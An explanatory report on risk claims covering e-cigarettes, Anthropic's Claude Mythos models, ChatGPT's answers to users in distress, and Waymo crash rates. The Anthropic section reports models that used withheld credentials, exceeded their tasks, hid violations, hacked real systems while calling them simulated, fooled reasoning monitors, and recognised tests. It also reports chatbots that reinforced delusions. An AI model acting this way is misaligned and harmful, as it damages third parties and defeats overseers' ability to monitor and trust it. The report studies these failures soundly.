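Even if e-cigarettes doubled smokers' chance of quitting, the model would give only a 6.7% probability of a net benefit. If trying an e-cigarette had no effect on whether young people started smoking, the probability would rise to 47.6%, even with no improvement in quitting. The models differ mostly on whether vaping leads non-smokers to smoke or replaces smoking.

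### What later data say about the assumptions

Trials now contradict the assumption that e-cigarettes slightly reduce smokers' chances of quitting. The 0.86 figure came from a mixture of trials and observational studies, and smokers who choose to vape may differ from those who don't, as smokers who chose light cigarettes did. Trials avoid that problem but are less representative of ordinary use, because they give a regulated product to people who have agreed to try to quit. A 2021 analysis cited in *Youth E-cigarette use in the United States* found no higher quit rate among e-cigarette users in the general population, while Public Health England's 2018 review credited e-cigarettes with at least 20,000 extra quitters a year in England. A modest benefit outside trials seems likely, but it is much less certain than the benefit within them.

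Levy's assumption about smoking rates can also be checked, since the ten years end in 2026. About 11% of American adults, nearly 30 million people, still smoke. That is close to the 10% in the pessimistic scenario and well above the 5% in the optimistic one. Smoking was already declining before e-cigarettes arrived, so vaping can have caused only part of the fall.

The evidence on young people has weakened the case made by Soneji and colleagues. Studies still find that young people who vape are about three times as likely to start smoking. But teenagers who are willing to try one nicotine product may be more willing to try another, and a meta-analysis cited in *A thematic analysis* could not establish whether vaping was the cause. Soneji and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty. If vaping had strongly caused smoking, the surge in vaping up to 2019 should have produced many new smokers.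 Instead, smoking among high school students fell from 8.0% in 2016 to 1.7% in 2024. It might have fallen faster without e-cigarettes, but a large effect of vaping on smoking is now hard to believe.

Nobody yet has the long-term data needed to settle the relative risk of vaping. The FDA has used an estimate of 15% of smoking's risk in a policy analysis, according to the University of California, San Francisco. The relative risk matters most for people who vape and would never have smoked. Soneji's model ignores them unless they go on to cigarettes. By the break-even formula, it takes 19 such newcomers to offset the benefit of one smoker switching completely if vaping carries 5% of smoking's risk, but only 1.5 if it carries 40%. About 4.1 million high school students vaped in 2019. If all of them had been newcomers who vaped for life, about 216,000 complete switchers would have offset the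 harm at 5%, and 2.7 million at 40%. The later fall in teenage vaping suggests that most of them will not vape for life.

On these data, e-cigarettes have probably reduced total harm in the United States, though far less than in Levy's optimistic scenario. That conclusion depends on the relative risk being low and on most teenage vapers quitting.

### Smokers who think vaping is just as harmful

While experts argued about whether the 95% figure was too generous, more people in Britain came to believe that e-cigarettes were at least as harmful as cigarettes. The share rose from 8.1% in 2013 to 22.1% in 2015, according to Public Health England. By 2026 it was 54% of adults, in a survey by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health that The Pharmaceutical Journal reports.

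American opinion moved the same way. Malt, Verron and colleagues (2020), in *Perception of the relative harm of electronic cigarettes compared to cigarettes*, found that the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 41.1% in 2013–14 to 25.3% in 2015–16. The researchers worked for the tobacco company Imperial Brands, but their data came from a large national study. The 2019 outbreak of lung injuries, most of which involved contaminated cannabis vapes, came too late to explain this fall.

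The belief that vaping is no better than smoking is wrong at every risk level in these models. Even if vaping carried 40% of smoking's risk, a smoker who stayed with cigarettes because of this belief would give up a large benefit.

It is less clear how many smokers the belief stops from switching. Public Health England said in 2015 that it "may be keeping millions of smokers from quitting", but a survey of beliefs cannot show that. Smokers who don't want to switch may also find it convenient to think that switching is pointless. The ZYN claim did not make smokers more likely to say they would use the product. Better information may need to come with an offer of the product, as it did in the Cochrane trials.

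## Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned, or best-behaved, model to date "by a significant margin" and added that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. Anthropic published both halves of this comparison together, whereas Philip Morris had kept its unfavourable test of Marlboro Lights to itself.

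Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends, including when nobody is watching. A model that gets around a security restriction to finish a task is misaligned, even if the user wanted the task done. Both of Anthropic's statements compare Mythos Preview with its earlier models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, previously its most capable. The statements are compatible because the claim about alignment concerns how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, while the claim about risk concerns how much harm all its use could cause.

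### The experienced guide

Anthropic compares Claude Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is safer than a careless novice on any given route but may put clients in more danger overall. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places, and the added danger can outweigh the guide's extra care.

According to the company, greater capability raised the risk in three ways:

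- **Greater harm per failure.** A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves or misunderstands a request. Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **Actions that are harder to follow.** The model often completes tasks in ways the average user would not expect, so casual checking catches less.
- **Less oversight.** The model can do useful work with more independence and more powerful tools, which gives users a reason to watch it less closely.

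Severity in the total-harm formula rises when each failure does more harm, and weaker oversight lets more failures through. The guide comparison also involves uptake, since people give a better model more and riskier work. Suppose a model misbehaves half as often per task but does twice as many tasks, and each failure causes one and a half times as much harm. Total harm then rises by half. The numbers are invented, but fairly ordinary changes like these can cancel a large improvement in behaviour.

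The comparison is too favorable to the model in one respect. Climbers choose the mountain and know it is dangerous, but an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on a computer step by step) can also harm people who never chose to use it.

### Better test results and a few dozen incidents

Anthropic reported large relative improvements over Opus 4.6, along with some absolute figures from its own internal use:

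| Behaviour | Compared with Opus 4.6, in tests | Absolute record |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people who seek to misuse it | Success rate of misuse attempts down by more than half | Already very low for Opus 4.6 |
| Deception | Related behaviours down by more than half | Clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its coding tool |
| Reckless or destructive actions | Less frequent, but with more dramatic consequences | A few dozen significant incidents in internal use |

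The fall in misuse is weak evidence about the incidents, because in most of them nobody had asked for anything harmful. The deception result is more relevant, but it has an exception. When outside testers started the model partway through a transcript in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

In most of the incidents, the model used unacceptable means to complete an assigned task. Early versions searched for login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and sometimes used them. One version published a user's internal material on a public website. When a researcher asked another version to end a single test run, it also shut down similar runs belonging to other staff. In rare cases, a version broke a rule and then tried to hide the violation.

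Nearly all of these incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective changes to training. The company considers the final version "greatly improved", though not completely free of the problem. But even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could truthfully have called them better aligned than their predecessor while they were causing the incidents.

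The incident count doesn't prove that Mythos Preview caused more harm than Opus 4.6. That would take a count for Opus 4.6 made with equal scrutiny, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, says that the company's monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6 came out. Staff might therefore have noticed more incidents even if nothing else had changed. The claim that Mythos Preview was the riskiest model is a plausible judgement based mainly on what it could do and how people used it, rather than on a measured total.

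### Why the tests gave little warning

Every version of Mythos Preview in use was rated less risky than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate propensities, or what a model tends to do. Such tests put both models in the same situation and count how often each misbehaves. This is the right way to compare propensities, but it holds constant everything that had changed in practice, including the difficulty of the work, the model's access to computer systems, and how closely people were watching. The old smoking machine used to measure tar had a similar limitation, but Anthropic's results, unlike the tar readings, were probably right about what they measured.

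The tests also differed from real use. Anthropic's automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested but did not write this down. Anthropic had not applied the same method to earlier models, so the figure can't show how much of the measured improvement came from models recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had called its most aligned model about six months earlier, was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

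Anthropic was worried enough about the new model's abilities to add a safety check before staff could use it widely as an agent. For 24 hours, only a small group of testers could use the first usable version while teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it work. The teams found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on February 24. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside analysis, describes the check as an important and overlooked detail.

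The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic's review found that the teams had not tested enough long tasks, and that the one-day limit had encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Because only a small group used the model, the check also covered fewer of the situations that other staff would put it in.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day, even with good tests. Later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. For behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, they would need about 3 million. Automated tests can produce that many responses, but Anthropic's could not reproduce the long sessions in which the problem arose.

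### Less oversight of a more reliable model

Anthropic's own staff are the clearest example of people overseeing a model less as it became more reliable. The company says in the system card that Mythos Preview reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment", and that staff therefore came to use it broadly, often with more powerful access and less human interaction than they had given earlier models. When staff first used the early versions, they did not know how risky those versions were.

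Checking a more reliable system less often can be reasonable, as the earlier arithmetic on complacency showed. But if failures become half as common and twice as harmful, total harm rises whenever reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Mythos Preview's failures were both rarer and more serious, so its better average behaviour was a poor guide to how much supervision it needed.

Oversight did not fall in every respect. Anthropic added the 24-hour check and used automated monitors to review what its internal coding agents had done. But its use of agents was growing quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's security team had determined by early April that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

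Human reviewers also dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. Automated monitors had flagged faults in Anthropic's training tasks, including tasks that a model could complete by cheating, and the dismissals kept faulty tasks in training longer. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

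Overwork may explain the dismissed warnings better than complacency caused by trust, because Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. The company's account of Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of the effect of trust, because it directly links the model's reliability to the decision to give it more independence. It shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The same problem is easier to measure in drivers who stop paying attention to the road.

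### The Mythos 5 incidents

By June 2026 Anthropic had a more capable successor, Claude Mythos 5. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and on September 9 it disclosed another case. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had left them connected. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its generally released products.

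The four incidents varied in seriousness:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
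- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who says the company told Congress much the same thing in a letter and later walked it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

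By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless. Mythos 5 had repeatedly interpreted evidence of a real network in ways that let it continue. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

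The model's reasoning also undermined oversight. Anthropic tested new monitors that read what a model writes as it works, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. A user who relied on the model's explanation could have been misled in the same way. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

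The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure a developer. The developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute told The Record that the behaviour was partly enabled by its test design but was more severe than it had expected.

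These incidents look very rare or quite common depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and related work, and found only the four incidents, which together comprised seven runs. In the institute's exercise, more than a fifth of runs went out of bounds. The larger search shows that such behaviour is rare across a very wide range of work, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when an agent with internet access and no cyber safeguards gets stuck on a hacking task.

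In a simulation based partly on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the newer models would do as much total harm as Mythos 5 if they met about 2.7 times as many such situations and each failure did as much harm as before.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems, so the statement is little reassurance.

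Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. This is good evidence about Fable 5 but less useful for judging Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to selected partners without those safeguards.

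### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment over the same months. It called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview in April. In August, it raised the estimate to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic said that the risk had risen, which avoided part of the problem with comparing each model only with the last one. But the labels have no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the increase from Opus 4.6 to the August models was 20% or tenfold.

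Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company acknowledges that the models may hide their actions better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a disclosed case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

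METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing unpublished examples, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

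The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. The review is more credible because this much criticism appeared even though Anthropic could have blocked it.

If METR is right, the risk stayed low mainly because of a limit on what the models can do, rather than the better alignment that Anthropic reported in April. Each new model can do more, and testers are finding the limit harder to locate. Before Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

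METR had much more access to internal data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up research with dangerous uses. Its conclusion was similarly mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

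### Does it help to disclose both halves?

By reporting that Claude Mythos Preview is both its best-aligned and its riskiest model, Anthropic fixes one problem with relative risk claims. Nobody who reads the system card's main findings on alignment could reasonably conclude that "best-aligned" means "least dangerous". The card explains how the model can be both best-aligned and riskiest, and Anthropic used it to urge outside partners not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Transformer reported both claims prominently, so the warning about risk also reached some people who would never read the 244-page card.

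Disclosure does less to reduce the harm itself. The developer whom Mythos 5 targeted and the companies whose systems Claude models entered were not customers deciding whether to use a model based on its system card. Anthropic also cannot disclose a risk it has not noticed. Staff had been using early versions of Mythos Preview for about six weeks when the card appeared, and the company's July explanation of the later incidents turned out to be too favourable to the models.

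The warning would also be more useful if it estimated how much the risk had grown. Even without a precise figure for the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic could publish the number of serious incidents for each successive model, along with how many tasks the model did and how closely people supervised it. Outsiders could then judge whether better behaviour was offsetting wider use.

Restricting access did more to contain the risk from outside use. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations working on cyber defence, which held down uptake. The few dozen incidents occurred inside the company, where no such limit applied and staff used the model heavily.

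Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale largely because of its hacking ability, not its alignment, and says that its safety framework, which links a model's abilities to required safeguards, did not require this. A model with the same alignment risk but weaker hacking skills might have gone on general sale. The "very low" rating in April also depended on the restriction, because Anthropic excluded outside use from the assessment on the grounds that so few customers had access.

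## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, had cut poor answers to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI did not say how often ChatGPT gave a poor answer before or after the update, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many people in distress still get one. Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, but it warned that the total risk had risen.

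OpenAI released the update on October 3, after working with more than 170 clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. It also added reminders to take breaks and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

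### How OpenAI measured the cut

OpenAI counts an answer as poor if it does not fully comply with the company's written guidelines for good behaviour. Poor answers could range from encouraging a delusion to leaving out a recommended step, so 65% fewer of them does not necessarily mean 65% less harm.

The company estimated the rate of poor answers in real conversations, asked clinicians to rate answers from different models, and ran automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each of three areas. One area is emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The headline figure of 65% to 80% comes from the real conversations.

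| Poor answers | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In real use, against August's GPT-5 | down 65% | down 65% | down about 80% |
| Rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | down 39% | down 52% | down 42% |
| In automated tests, August's GPT-5 to October's | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than August's GPT-5. The cases they reviewed may have been harder, or August's GPT-5 may have been no better than GPT-4o in these conversations. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers, and random disagreement makes any difference between two models look smaller.

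The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would score higher on such a test. On two older OpenAI self-harm tests, the failure rate fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. On the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, it fell by about 90% and 95%.

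Outsiders could not check the tests. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), writing about the system card for the next model, GPT-5.1, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the names of the categories. OpenAI has since released an open set of test conversations that anyone can use to compare models (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

All of these measures improved, so the October model very likely answered better than the August one. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary use.

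### How many poor answers could remain

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder calculated that the first two groups contained 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for the third. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overstate the total.

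These counts are rough because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged only 4 in every 10,000 ordinary users, more than half of the 0.07% would be errors. The system will also miss people whose signs are subtle, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

To get from people to poor answers, a reader also needs the failure rate, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning received one relevant answer a week:

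| Assumed failure rate before the update | Poor answers a week before | Poor answers a week after a 65% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 42,000 |
| 30% | 360,000 | 126,000 |

The number of people and the 65% cut are based on OpenAI's estimates, while the failure rates and the figure of one answer per person are assumptions. Someone planning suicide probably exchanges many messages with the chatbot, which would raise every figure in the table. OpenAI must have estimated the failure rate before and after the update to calculate the cut, so it could publish both numbers.

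ChatGPT's user base has grown by half since then. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, put weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If the same share of users were in distress, 1.8 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning. But use would have to grow almost threefold to cancel a 65% cut in the rate of poor answers. If nothing else had changed since the update, there would be about half as many poor answers as before it. On these figures, OpenAI's improvement has outweighed the growth in users, unless people in distress now use ChatGPT far more heavily.

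The failure rate may have fallen further in later models. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 gave fewer undesirable responses in sensitive conversations than earlier models, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. In September 2026 OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. If these claims are right, the improvements compound, but OpenAI has again compared each model only with earlier ones.

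### Does the improvement last in long conversations?

Many of the worst reported cases developed over weeks of chatting, so a model that answers one message well may still fail the people at greatest risk. In October 2025 OpenAI said its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The accompanying results covered conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, a fairly obvious warning sign.

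The model had more difficulty recognizing warning signs that appeared gradually. In May 2026 OpenAI announced another update, which included short notes that carry safety information between conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk became clear only over time. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39%.

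If ChatGPT's success rate rose by 50%, it was at most 67% before the update, because it cannot exceed 100%. The earlier model therefore failed at least a third of these tests, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. OpenAI chose the tests to be hard, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but it does show that the "over 95%" figure applied to only one kind of long conversation.

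Independent researchers have also found large improvements. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model versions from several companies. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, so they provide little evidence of what happens after hundreds.

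*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used much longer chat histories. The researchers collected real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, then replayed parts of those chats to newer models. GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same chats, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

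The researchers chose conversations because they had gone badly, and 18 people cannot represent everyone who uses ChatGPT, so 41.1% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. The increase is more informative than the level, and suggests that a test of short conversations will understate the number of poor answers that remain. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusion-linked behaviour in 32.3% of replies. The clinicians in OpenAI's report used GPT-4o as their comparison, so part of any improvement over it made up for this earlier decline.

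Models also have trouble with requests that look like ordinary tasks. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write a farewell note for them.

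After a US teenager's death, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death lawsuit and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch. Such encouragement is clearly better than none, but it does not show that the rest of a conversation was safe.

It is harder for a model to meet clinicians' standards than to improve on last year's model. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 718 crisis conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Across 25 leading models, the median met 71.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended source of help or safety step 35.3% of the time. Scores were lower in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%), although the longer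 conversations may simply have been harder.

Safeguards outside the model can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports on a test in which the system meant to warn parents of suicidal teenagers did not do so. The small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats cannot keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A lower rate of poor answers reduces that team's work only if the number of users does not grow faster than that rate falls.

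### Does ChatGPT cause the distress?

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and emotional distress are "universally present in human societies", so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the 1.2 million as people ChatGPT has harmed. The share of users who are suicidal does not show whether ChatGPT caused their suicidal thoughts, worsened them or helped.

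The reply works less well for emotional reliance. People were lonely before ChatGPT, but only people who use it can become too attached to it. The reply also doesn't excuse a poor answer, since encouraging a delusion can do harm whatever caused the delusion.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how ChatGPT affects its users. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

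That link doesn't establish cause, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not measure whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

### Replacing no help, or replacing people

A person who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have told nobody, or might have talked to a therapist or friend. The earlier substitution formula doesn't work here because it counts the risk of using neither product as zero, and a person in distress is at risk even without a chatbot.

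Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person in distress has a risk of 100 with no help, 90 with a chatbot and 60 with a therapist or close friend. Using the chatbot lowers the risk by 10 for each person who had nobody and raises it by 30 for each person who uses it in place of human help, so one person in the second group cancels the benefit to three in the first. If a better model lowers the chatbot's figure to 80, both changes become 20, and one person in the second group cancels the benefit to only one in the first. The better model helps both groups, but it could still raise total harm if enough people responded to the improvement by giving up human help.

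The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot designed for therapy. In the 2025 Therabot trial, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users and anxiety symptoms by 31%, both significantly more than in the waiting group.

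The Therabot trial supports the idea that a chatbot can be better than no treatment. It does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in the trial was assigned to one. People on a waiting list also know they are not being treated, which can make the treatment look better by comparison. The result may not apply to ChatGPT, since Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations and staff monitored its messages during the trial.

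Chatbots are reaching people who need help. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* cites a survey in which nearly half of chatbot users with mental health problems said they turned to AI for support. The figure does not show how many of them had no other help, and how many used AI alongside a therapist or in place of one.

The evidence of displacement is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case shows that someone with access to care may still confide only in a chatbot. Nobody can know whether she would have told a person if she had not had ChatGPT, and one case cannot show how common such behavior is.

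A model can make displacement less likely by directing people to human help. Transluce found that recent models do this significantly more often than older ones. In 82% of the cases where Rein and colleagues found that a model had recognised the crisis but missed a step, the final reply still offered some route to human help.

Recommending a professional is different from suggesting that the user spend less time with the chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in November and December 2025, soon after OpenAI's update. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional user who was gradually becoming psychotic. The newer GPT-5.1 Instant was much better than GPT-4o at treating the situation as a mental health problem. It first did so on day 7 and did so consistently from day 21, while GPT-4o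 did not start until day 22.

But GPT-5.1 Instant never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, and tended to present itself as the user's helper. Three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic recommended a break on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. The study used only one scripted conversation per model, so the exact number of days may be partly due to chance.

Neither approach is clearly better for everyone. A chatbot that keeps talking may be valuable to a person who has nobody else, and one that keeps telling that person to leave could take away their only support. Advice to step away is probably safer for someone who has a therapist or a worried family, or whose delusions are about the chatbot itself. Choosing well between the two approaches would require knowing what other help a user has and what share of users have none. Neither OpenAI's percentages nor these trials provide that information.

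## Driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the kind of absolute rates that OpenAI left out. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Tesla executives have claimed that cars using the company's driver-assistance software are up to ten times safer than human drivers. Waymo's figure holds up well when researchers change the comparison, but Tesla's shrinks a great deal.

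### How Waymo builds its benchmark

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 expected from the benchmark. Both numbers include crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

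Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. The human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

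Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. This adjustment is the most debatable step, because the estimate is national and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall to 74%. The airbag comparison needs no such adjustment and still shows an 82% advantage.

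Waymo cannot adjust its crash comparison for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if its taxis do more late-night driving than ordinary motorists, the comparison understates the taxis' advantage.

### Who has checked it

Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's method and its results up to 56.7 million miles. Waymo also releases its mileage and a list of its crashes, which outsiders can match with the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

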